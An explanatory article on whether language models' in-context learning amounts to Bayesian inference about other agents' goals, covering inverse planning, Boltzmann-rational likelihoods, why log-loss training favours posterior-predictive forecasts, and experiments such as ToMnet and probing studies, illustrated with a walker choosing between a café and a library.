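# Can in-context learning implement Bayesian inference about other agents' intentions?

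## What it means to infer an intention by Bayes' rule

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) that could come next. These probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the tokens that actually came next get more probability. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still learn a new task from its input. If the input is three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, the model will usually continue with the French for the fourth.

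This adaptation, with the weights fixed, is in-context learning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) credits GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, with the first systematic demonstration. The term then mostly meant learning from a few worked examples, but many researchers now use it, as *Nested Learning* (2025) does, for any way a model adapts to and learns from its context. The context can also be a record of someone's actions, such as the moves in a game or a shopper's last ten purchases. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) called the mechanisms of this adaptation inside the network "still largely unknown".

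One influential theory treats in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference. On this view, text has hidden causes, such as its topic or the task someone is carrying out, and the model predicts as if it had weighed the possible causes against the text so far. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, formalise a model's output as inference over such latent concepts. Training on prediction gives some reason to expect this, since Bayesian forecasts of a sequence with hidden causes are the best on average. People's goals and beliefs are also hidden causes of their behaviour. If the theory holds for them, a model that reads a record of someone's behaviour should be able to narrow down that person's goals.

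### Goals as latent variables

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a mouse in a maze or a chess program. An observer can see the agent's actions but not its goal. Statisticians call the goal a latent variable because it affects the data without appearing in them. Goals are hard to infer because almost any behaviour is consistent with many of them. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) begins with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, then suddenly turns and runs back the way she came. She could have remembered something important or seen somebody she wants to avoid, and her movements alone don't show which.

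The observer therefore needs some sense of which goals are common, and some sense of how a person with a given goal would behave. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × ∏ P(action | state, g)

Here g is a candidate goal, and the state is the situation in which the agent took each action, including where it stood and what blocked its way. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. P(action | state, g) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take the observed action in that state. The sign ∏ means that the likelihoods of all the actions are multiplied together. The observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then rescales the results to sum to one, as ∝ indicates, to get the posterior. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the goal stays the same throughout and that, given the goal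 and the current state, earlier actions carry no further information about the next one.

The likelihood is where a theory of behaviour enters. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best:

P(action | state, g) = exp(β × Q) / Σ exp(β × Q′)

Q is the value of the action to an agent with goal g. Baker and colleagues define it as the value of the situation the action leads to, minus a penalty for taking it. The sum runs over all the actions open to the agent, each with its own value Q′. The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses the best action. The agent chooses completely at random when β is zero and always picks the best option as β goes to infinity (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement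 learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by pursuing reward. Developers also rely on the formula when they train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers.

Researchers have justified the exponential form in at least two ways. *LESS is More* (2020) derives it from the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that people choose each option with probability proportional to its desirability; the formula follows if desirability grows exponentially with reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, instead assume that a person settles for good enough, falling short of the best possible reward by some average amount. Of the many patterns of choice that would produce that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption about how the person errs. These arguments support the exponential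 form as a sensible default, but real people depart from it in ways that can badly mislead an observer.

### A walker, a café and a library

Suppose a walker is on a street with a café at one end and a library at the other, and is heading for one of them. The observer gives each destination a prior probability of 0.5. At every point the walker can step in either direction. A step towards the goal has a higher value than a step away from it, and the difference multiplied by β is 2. A walker heading for the library therefore steps towards it with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1), which is 0.88, and towards the café with probability 0.12. For a walker heading for the café, these probabilities are reversed.

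The observer sees one step towards the library. The two products are 0.5 × 0.88 for the library and 0.5 × 0.12 for the café, so after rescaling the library has a posterior of 0.88. A second step the same way raises the posterior to 0.98. If the walker is less reliable, or cares less about the detour, β times the difference might be only 0.5. Each correct step then has probability 0.62, and the library's posterior is only 0.62 after one step and 0.73 after two.

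| Steps seen towards the library | Posterior for the library (β × difference = 2) | Forecast that the next step is towards the library | Posterior for the library (β × difference = 0.5) | Forecast that the next step is towards the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Two | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. Each step towards the library multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(2), about 7.4, and each step towards the café divides them by the same amount, so one step each way returns the observer to the prior odds. The posterior also depends on the prior. An observer who knows that this walker goes to the café nine times in ten will give the library a probability of only 0.45 after one step towards it, and 0.86 after two.

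The forecast columns show the posterior predictive. To forecast the next step, the observer takes the forecast that each goal would give and averages them, weighted by the posterior:

P(next action | past actions) = Σ P(next action | state, g) × P(g | past actions)

After one step, the forecast probability is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 0.79. This is lower than the 0.88 probability that the library is the goal, because even a walker heading for the library sometimes steps the wrong way.

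A language model outputs forecasts of this kind. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that in-context learning works directly with the posterior predictive, so training determines the balance between prior and likelihood, and nobody can set it separately. Working directly with the posterior predictive also makes a single forecast hard to interpret. An observer who was already certain of the library, but who thought walkers rather unreliable (β times the difference at about 1.3), would give the next step the same 0.79. The two observers' forecasts differ only as evidence accumulates. After the second step, the original observer's forecast rises to 0.87, while the forecast of the observer certain of the library stays at 0.79. To find out what a model has inferred, a tester has to follow its forecasts over several observations or vary the situation.

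### Inverse planning and its engineering cousin

Planning starts with a goal and produces actions. In 2005, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed that people understand one another by reversing this process, inferring goals from actions. They called this inverse planning, by analogy with the idea that vision is computer graphics in reverse. In their first experiment, sixteen observers watched a mouse run through a simple maze to a piece of cheese. In one condition, the mouse kept passing through the same unmarked spot on the way. With each run, the observers grew more confident that it would do so again from a new starting place. A posterior changes in the same way when repeated evidence counts against a prior that favors the simpler goal.

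Four years later, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reported a fuller test. Sixteen people watched short animations of a dot moving across a grid with three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall in the way. The wall was either solid or had a gap. Each animation stopped partway along the path, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The experimenters varied the path, the wall and the position of C to produce 36 conditions and 99 clips. They averaged the ratings over participants and compared them with the posteriors from several versions of the model.

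The predictions of a model that let the dot change its goal along the way correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model that assumed one fixed goal. The fitted values of β help explain the difference. The fixed-goal model fit best with a β of 0.5, because it could explain detours only as noise, while the changing-goal model fit best with a β of 2.0. An observer who considers too few possible goals will tend to conclude that the agent is erratic.

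Baker and colleagues also tried a simpler heuristic, which uses only the dot's last step and picks whichever goal the dot has just moved towards. Its fit to people's average ratings was 0.96. The heuristic and the full model gave much the same answer on most clips, so the evidence for inverse planning comes largely from the few where they differed. In these, the wall had a gap but the dot went round the wall, and its latest steps fitted A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since a dot bound for B would have cut through the gap. The heuristic rated the two about equal. So people seem to use the whole path and the shortcuts not taken, at least in mazes. Because the ratings are averages, the fit is weak evidence of how any one participant reasoned.

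*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to beliefs. In one scene, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he was hoping to find a Mexican truck, which is not in the scene. Over 73 scenarios, the model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A rule based on motion cues, with its weights fitted to the data, nearly matched the full model on beliefs (0.77) but did much worse on desires (0.62).

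Inverse reinforcement learning is a closely related problem in engineering. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, and looks for behaviour that scores highly. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define the inverse problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. One use is to let a machine learn a skill from a demonstrator without anyone specifying the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early algorithms for the problem and identified its central difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Bayesian inverse planning handles this ambiguity by assigning probabilities to the candidates, and it relies on the prior to choose among them.

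Both approaches usually need a person to write out the candidate goals in advance. Some researchers now use a language model for this. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) has the model propose hypotheses about an agent's preferences and estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. In the full version of the system, an ordinary calculation outside the model then applies Bayes' rule. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 more narrowly, to supply the probability that a person with a certain plan would give a certain instruction. That system's inferences correlated with those of human observers at 0.97. Such hybrids clearly perform Bayesian inference, because it is an explicit step in their programs.

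### What "implements" can mean

In in-context learning, the network takes in a record of an agent's behavior and outputs a forecast, with no line of code that explicitly applies Bayes' rule. The claim that it implements Bayesian inference can therefore mean several things, some much stronger than others.

Inferring an intention by Bayes' rule can mean simply that a network's outputs match those of a Bayesian reasoner. For example, the network gives another step towards the library a probability of 0.79 after one such step and 0.87 after two. To check for a match, a tester who knows the prior and the likelihood computes the exact posterior, or the forecast that follows from it, and compares it with the network's outputs. A match does not show how the network produces them. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) explains the distinction using the vision scientist David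 Marr's levels of analysis. Bayes' rule can specify the best answer to a problem, or it can be the procedure used to find an answer, and behaviour that fits the specification tempts people to assume the procedure. Researchers who study people acknowledge this distinction. Baker and colleagues (2017), for example, described their thesis as "a computational-level claim", meaning one about the problem people solve and not about the algorithm. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, draws on David Hume to reach a similar conclusion, that correct posterior predictions do not by themselves establish that a learner believes what it has learned or can put it to general use.

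A network can also match a Bayesian observer in one situation but not in another. In the example above, a network would give the same answers as the Bayesian observer if it counted steps towards the library, subtracted steps towards the café and looked up the result in a table. If the café end of the street were closed, a walker bound for either place would have to set off towards the library. The first step would then be uninformative, so a Bayesian observer would keep the probability of the library at 0.5, while the counting network would raise it to 0.88.

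A stronger claim is that the network encodes the right beliefs, meaning that some quantity in its activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer as it processes text, tracks the posterior. Researchers search for this quantity with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity out of the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that even a successful probe may be picking up another feature that merely correlates with the target, that a flexible enough probe can exploit noise, and that later layers may never use the information it finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues, who deleted the information a probe had found and observed how the network's output changed. The probe's performance did not reliably predict how much the network depended on that information.

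The strongest claim is that the network uses its encoded beliefs to produce its outputs. Testing it requires an intervention in which the experimenter changes the encoded belief, keeps the text the same, and checks whether the output shifts to match the new belief. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a network that predicts moves in a board game from transcripts of play. Changing the network's internal record of the board shifted its predictions towards moves that are legal on the altered board. The equivalent for the walker would be to overwrite "library" with "café" in the activations and check whether the network then predicts steps towards the café.

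Most of the evidence on language models is about matching. Theorems about optimal prediction describe the forecasts of an ideally trained network, not its activations. Tests of preference inference, goal recognition and theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others) mostly score answers. Testing for encoding or use requires access to the network itself, and far fewer studies have tested for either in a task about what another agent wants.

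In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested all three claims on the same models and found that a model can satisfy some without satisfying the others. In their task, a user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, based on hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The model must recommend a flight and learn from each choice. They compared two versions of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model, that differ only in whether further training taught them to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations or the user's true choices. Both versions' weights are fixed before a new user appears, so whatever the model learns about that user it learns in context.

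The Bayes-trained version agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, and the version trained on true choices agreed 69 per cent of the time; chance would give a third. Probes decoded beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, and these were somewhat closer to the ideal assistant's beliefs in the Bayes-trained one. The experimenters overwrote part of those activations with a typical pattern for a different preference and checked whether the recommendation changed only when it should. The Bayes-trained version scored 0.77 on this test. The other scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, which suggests that its beliefs about the user had little effect on its recommendations. Using its decoded beliefs in an explicit expected-value calculation raised its accuracy by nine percentage points, compared with two for the Bayes-trained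 version.

The intervention had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers at once, because editing a single token at a single layer had no effect. Even the better model scored well below perfect. The beliefs could still be read from the upper layers, but changing them there no longer affected the recommendation.

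## Why training to predict sequences favours Bayesian prediction

Developers usually train a language model to minimise its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a token with a forecast probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit and a token with a probability of 1/8 has a loss of three. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that when the training sequences come from many different sources, the forecasts with the lowest average loss are those of a Bayesian observer whose prior matches the mix of sources in the training data.

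### From log loss to the posterior predictive

Each training sequence x has a hidden cause θ, which for a walker is the destination. A cause θ occurs with probability P(θ) and produces the sequence x with probability P(x | θ). The model never receives θ. It only assigns a probability π(x) to each sequence, by multiplying its forecasts for the successive items. Its average loss is

L = −Σ P(θ) Σ P(x | θ) log π(x)

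where the outer sum runs over causes and the inner sum over sequences. Because π(x) does not depend on θ, the sum over causes simply adds up how often each sequence occurs overall:

L = −Σ P(x) log π(x), with P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ)

Adding and subtracting log P(x) splits the loss into two parts:

L = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x) / π(x)]

The sum on the left is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The sum on the right is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree on every sequence that occurs. Training can therefore lower the loss only by shrinking this divergence.

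Sequence probabilities are products of one-step forecasts, so the divergence also splits up step by step:

L = entropy + Σ E[ KL( P(next | history) ‖ π(next | history) ) ]

The sum now runs over positions in the sequence, and E averages over histories, weighted by how often each occurs in training. To reach the minimum, the model must give the true conditional forecast after every such history. Because the training sequences come from a mixture of causes, that forecast is the posterior predictive, with each cause's frequency in the training data as its prior.

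The walker is again heading for a café or a library, but this time 80 per cent of the walkers in the training data go to the café. After one step towards the library, the prior times the likelihood is 0.2 × 0.88 for the library and 0.8 × 0.12 for the café, so the library has a posterior of 0.65. The probability of another step towards the library is 0.65 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.12, or 0.61. When the destinations were equally common, the posterior was 0.88 and the probability of another step was 0.79.

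Counting walkers gives the same answer. Of 1,000 training walkers, 200 are bound for the library, and about 176 of them step towards it first. Of the 800 bound for the café, about 95 make the same first step by mistake. Of these 271 walkers, about 166, or 61 per cent, take a second step towards the library. A network that learns only how often each step follows that first one will therefore give the Bayesian forecast, even though nothing in its training states that walkers have destinations.

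After the first step, the Bayesian forecast of 0.61 has an average loss of 0.96 bits, and other forecasts have a higher loss. A network that treated the two destinations as equally common would forecast 0.79 and lose 1.08 bits on average. One that considered only the more likely destination would forecast 0.88 and lose 1.30 bits.

A network could store these frequencies in a table for short walks, but this becomes impractical after 20 steps, when there are about a million possible histories. The posterior, however, depends only on the number of steps towards the library minus the number towards the café, which has 21 possible values after 20 steps. Statisticians call this difference a sufficient statistic because it keeps everything in the history that is relevant to the forecast. Ortega and colleagues argue that a network trained to the optimum must carry a sufficient statistic in its memory.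 The loss does not require this statistic to be the smallest possible one or to take the form of a probability for each goal.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation identifies the best possible forecasts, but a given network may not produce them. The network must have enough capacity to represent them, and training must then find them, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption".

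Training also uses a finite sample of sequences. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split a trained model's squared error into its distance from the Bayesian prediction and the uncertainty that remains even for a Bayesian observer. They studied a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at each position draw on other positions in the text. They proved an upper limit on the distance from the Bayesian prediction, which falls as the number and length of the training prompts grow. Their simplified transformer gives every example in the prompt equal weight, so the exact rates at which the limit falls may not apply to real language models.

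The argument also holds only if new cases come from the training mixture. A network that has learned perfectly from café-goers will still favour the café in its predictions for a town where most people go to the library. Even without such a shift, a network can predict badly after rare histories, because the loss weights each history by its frequency. Being badly wrong about one history in a million barely raises the loss. People with unusual goals produce unusual histories, so the guarantee is weakest for them.

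### Networks trained on known mixtures

Researchers can test the argument directly when they choose the mixture and can calculate the exact posterior. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and four tasks in which the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian solution.

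Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with the Bayesian observer's running counts. They could map a network's memory state to a Bayesian state that gave nearly the same output. Mapping Bayesian states to network states often failed, probably because the networks kept more information than they needed. For example, a Bayesian observer of a coin has the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may have a different state for each. In the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that mapped well onto the Bayesian ones, since random connections can preserve a history without using it. The match in outputs is therefore better evidence than the match in states that training mattered.

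Transformers can come very close to the same optimum. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained transformers, called prior-data fitted networks, on artificial datasets generated from a chosen prior. The trained network takes a new dataset as input and predicts a missing value in one pass, without changing its weights. For a standard prior over smooth curves, its predictions were nearly identical to the exact Bayesian predictions. When the smoothness and scale of the curves were also unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times faster.

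These results concern one family of problems at a time, but an observer of people must also work out what kind of person it is watching. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a transformer on examples from two groups of linear functions. One of the ten weights was always 3 in one group and −3 in the other, while the remaining nine varied. The transformer's error almost exactly matched that of the exact Bayesian predictor for the mixture at every prompt length, including prompts too short to determine the function. It did not need to identify the group before making a prediction, because averaging over both groups combines the two steps. Similarly, a network can predict a walker's next step without ever committing to a single guess about the destination.

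Panwar and colleagues also traced the networks' apparent general bias towards simple explanations to the prior of the training mixture. When they trained a transformer on a mixture in which slowly varying waves were more common than fast ones, it favoured slow waves after two examples. The preference disappeared when all frequencies were equally common.

If a network has learned the Bayesian solution, it should also make the same mistakes as an exact Bayesian predictor with the same prior. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this on transformers trained on sequences in which each token stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol follows its own random process. In one test, they shuffled the tokens' meanings without any signal to the network. The transformer lost 2.31 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the true process, and the exact Bayesian predictor,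 with the same mistaken assumptions, lost 2.30 bits more. In another test, they replaced both processes partway through a sequence, although the processes had never changed within a training sequence. Long after the switch, the transformer's extra loss from it was still 0.350 bits per token, compared with a predicted 0.345. A network trained only on walkers with fixed destinations should be similarly slow to recover when a walker changes destination.

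Transformers needed more capacity to learn structure that is not visible in the tokens. When the pairing of tokens with symbols changed from one sequence to the next, two-layer transformers did about as well after 1,024 tokens as a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairing. Eight-layer transformers with more training came close to the full Bayesian solution, with an excess loss of 0.040 bits compared with its 0.038. Goals are also hidden structure, so a small or briefly trained network may predict behaviour fairly well without having learned to use them. A network trained on enough different tasks can also outperform the exact Bayesian predictor on tasks outside its training mixture.

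### Documents with a hidden concept

In all these experiments, the network trains on the kind of sequence it later predicts. Language models train on ordinary documents but learn from prompts that look quite different. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed the explanation that most later work builds on. Their example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, then the words "Marie Curie was". Encyclopedia biographies often move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that has learned to recognise biographies can infer that the prompt shares this pattern and continue with "Polish".

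Xie and colleagues represent each document by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each one. A latent concept θ, such as "biography", sets the probabilities of moving from state to state. To predict the next token well, the language model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Prompts complicate this because they join independent examples. A prompt may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which biographies rarely do, so each such jump is misleading evidence about the concept.

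Their main theorem gives a condition under which the misleading evidence does not matter. Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt. For every rival concept θ, the following must hold:

Σ KL(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left-hand side measures how far the rival's predictions are from the true ones, summed over the tokens of one example. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the error that comes from starting each example afresh and from the separator between examples. If the condition holds, the posterior weight of every rival shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that θ* is among the concepts in that distribution.

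The walker example shows what the left-hand side measures. Each step by a walker bound for the library adds an average of 1.52 to the natural logarithm of the odds that the library is the destination. For the less reliable walker, who steps the right way with probability 0.62, the average gain is only 0.12, so an observer needs about twelve times as many steps to reach the same confidence.

If a rival concept fails the condition, its predictions must be close to those of the true concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, under further assumptions, the prediction error then still falls as the examples get longer, so the model can predict well without identifying the true concept.

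To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about ten million tokens, generated from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it became more accurate as prompts contained more and longer examples. In-context learning failed when the training documents all shared one concept, when the transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. A Bayesian account predicts the last failure, because evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero.

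On GINC, a model with a lower loss can still do worse on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the largest transformer had a slightly lower loss on held-out documents than the LSTM (1.33 against 1.35) but answered fewer of the longest prompts correctly (85 per cent against 96 per cent). Prompts are improbable sequences under the training distribution, so errors on them barely affect the average loss. The same could be true of a record of someone's choices pasted into a chatbot, if records in that format are rare in its training data.

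*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so researchers cannot compare a model's predictions with it to tell Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts.

### From concepts to people

In Xie and colleagues' theory, the causes are topics and formats. Andreas (2022) extended the idea to writers in *Language Models as Agent Models*. In his model, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces text, which is all the language model receives. This has the same structure as the derivation above, with the writer's beliefs and desires as θ. If writers with different goals would continue a passage differently, a model that can tell those writers apart will have a lower loss.

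Andreas tested this on a toy encyclopedia with three kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels. A probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. This is about as accurate as possible, since exact Bayesian inference from five propositions would be right 97.9 per cent of the time if the two sets are the same size and do not overlap. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89 per cent of what it generated fitted that kind of author.

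The evidence he gathers from real text is more indirect. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon reviews, and it developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was positive or negative. This unit classified film reviews with 92 per cent accuracy, and changing its value changed the tone of the network's text. In another study, a model's share of true answers rose from about 38 to 58 per cent when it was told that a careful "Professor Smith" was answering the questions. Both results fit the idea that a model infers something about the writer and uses it. But approval of a product is much simpler to infer than a plan, and the professor prompt states the goal outright.

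The mathematics also doesn't show that a network must infer the writer's goals. Using any feature of the history that improves the forecast lowers the loss, whether or not that feature is a goal. Suppose some of the library-goers want a book and others are meeting a friend there. They take the same steps along the street, so distinguishing them doesn't improve the network's forecast. If the library closes, the book-seekers might go home while the others phone their friends. The distinction then improves the forecast, but training favours learning it only if the data include enough closures. Similarly, a writer's hidden motive affects the loss only if it shows up somewhere in the text.

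Much text also describes other people's behaviour. A model that predicts a story about a walker is predicting what a storyteller would write, and storytellers choose interesting events. The model therefore learns a prior over written accounts of people, which may differ a good deal from a prior over people. Andreas adds that some text has no communicative intention behind it. He also notes that working out what someone with a given goal will do can require a longer search through possible plans than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out in one pass.

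A network can infer the right hidden cause, or latent variable, without predicting any better. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary transformers with a version that had to compress the examples into a short summary and predict from that. The summaries often captured the true latent variable, but the modified networks generally did no better on cases unlike their training data, because the part that turned the summary into a prediction did not use it properly. When the researchers replaced that part with the correct formula on some tasks, performance on unfamiliar cases improved greatly. In predicting agents, the formula corresponds to a model of how goals lead to actions, and without such a model, knowing a person's goal is of little use for predicting what they will do in a new situation.

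### Gradient descent and copying

Some researchers explain in-context learning without invoking Bayes' rule. One mechanism they propose is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error. Panwar and colleagues describe 2022 experiments by Akyürek and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues, who found that transformers with a single attention layer learn to imitate one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. This step updates a small linear model that exists only in the transformer's activations, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

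The gradient-descent account mostly describes the procedure, whereas the Bayesian account specifies the answer that the procedure should reach. The two can agree exactly. When a prompt has fewer examples than there are unknown weights, many linear functions fit it perfectly, and Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers' predictions match the one with the smallest weights. That function is Bayes-optimal for the prior in their experiments, and gradient descent also converges to it when started from zero. A single step stops short of it, so a very shallow network that takes only one step does not make Bayesian predictions. Panwar and colleagues suggest that shallow networks use gradient descent because it is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that their capacity allows. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that transformers get closer to the Bayesian answer as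 their capacity grows.

The other mechanism is copying. An induction head, which is part of a transformer, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Mittal and colleagues link such heads to a broader strategy of comparing a new case with the examples in the prompt, without inferring what produced them. Copying can be part of a Bayesian solution, because what followed a token before is often good evidence about what will follow it now. Feder and Urbanke measured how much the order of earlier tokens, which copying uses, improved forecasts. When each token made particular successors more likely, the improvement was 0.262 bits for the exact Bayesian predictor and 0.263 for the transformer. Neither improved when successive tokens were independent.

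The accounts do conflict if copying is meant to explain everything. When a token appears for the first time, there is no earlier continuation to copy. Feder and Urbanke found that their transformer still beat a uniform guess by 0.79 bits at such positions when certain tokens were common regardless of which token came before, since it could learn that preference from the rest of the sequence. Without this shared preference, its advantage was less than 0.0005 bits. For the walker, this would mean using their earlier walks to learn where they like to go, then predicting their first step on a street where nobody has yet seen them walk.

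## How a prior over agents is learned

A network that minimises log loss on a mixture of sources predicts as if it held a prior matching that mixture. If the sources are agents, this prior covers what agents tend to want and do, and a few observations of a new agent can update it. This kind of training is called meta-learning because the network learns from many agents how to learn about a new one.

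### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, a network that predicts an agent's actions in a new episode from its behaviour in a few past ones. The agents move around small grids with walls and coloured objects. ToMnet trains on many agents, one at a time, without labels or access to their rewards. Its weights are fixed after training, so it learns about each new agent in context.

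ToMnet combines three networks. The character network turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and sums the vectors into a character embedding. The mental-state network takes this embedding and the current episode so far, and produces a second embedding that represents the agent's present state of mind. The prediction network uses both embeddings and the current layout of the grid to output probabilities for the agent's next action, the object the agent will eventually take and the squares it will visit. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights, which are the same for every agent, to a prior, and a particular agent's embedding to a posterior.

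They first tested ToMnet on agents with no goals. Each agent chose among five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put) with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, a typical agent repeated a single action almost every time. In another, agents varied their actions much more. Suppose a Bayesian observer has seen an agent act n times and choose action k on n_k of those occasions. The observer's forecast is

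P(next action is k) = (n_k + a) / (n + 5a)

where a is small if the population is repetitive and large if it is varied. Before any observation, every action has a probability of 0.2. After one step to the left, the probability of another is 0.96 in the repetitive population (a = 0.01) but only 0.25 in the varied one (a = 3).

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each population, and each network's predictions approximated those of a Bayesian observer. The predictions were worse when the new agent came from a different population, as they would be for a Bayesian observer with the wrong prior. A ToMnet trained on both populations learned a prior that covered both and inferred which one an agent came from.

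The next agents had goals in grids that each contained four objects. Each agent had its own fixed rewards for the objects and planned the best route, with a small penalty per step. ToMnet predicted their behavior better than chance even without any past episodes, because all these agents move out of corners and take an object if it is the only one they can reach. In one version, the penalty was fifty times larger for a fifth of the agents, so they usually went to the nearest object. If an agent had taken a long route to an orange object in a past episode, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in a new grid. ToMnet predicted a repeat choice with much less confidence when the agent had taken the nearest object. Inverse planning leads to the same conclusion, since the short distance explains the choice about as well as a preference does.

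Rabinowitz and colleagues also adapted the Sally-Anne test, which tests whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In the original, somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and the child says where the owner will look for it. In the grid version, an agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. It saw its preferred object, then walked away to reach a subgoal, and the objects sometimes swapped places when it got there. Agents rarely went back to the old location if they could see the swap, but went back as usual if they could not. ToMnet's input included the whole grid, yet it correctly predicted both patterns for new agents.

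The results were much the same when ToMnet's training had included no swaps, so it had not just memorised how agents react to them. It could have learned that agents act on what they have seen, or a cruder rule that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next step. Its predictions partly fit the cruder rule, because they changed gradually with distance and not abruptly at the edge of the agent's view. But when agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet inferred this from their past behaviour and adjusted its predictions, which a single rule about distance would not explain.

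### Learning rewards from a few demonstrations

ToMnet predicts an agent's behaviour without having to output what the agent wants, whereas meta-learned inverse reinforcement learning outputs a reward function that a planner can use in environments where the agent has not been observed.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes an image of a scene and outputs rewards. Given a few demonstrations of a new task, their method adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent. One step is

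φ = θ − s × ∇L(θ)

where θ is the starting weights, φ the adjusted weights and s the size of the step. The loss L is low when the demonstrations are probable under the network's rewards, and ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest. Training on many tasks selects the θ from which this adjustment best explains further demonstrations of the same task.

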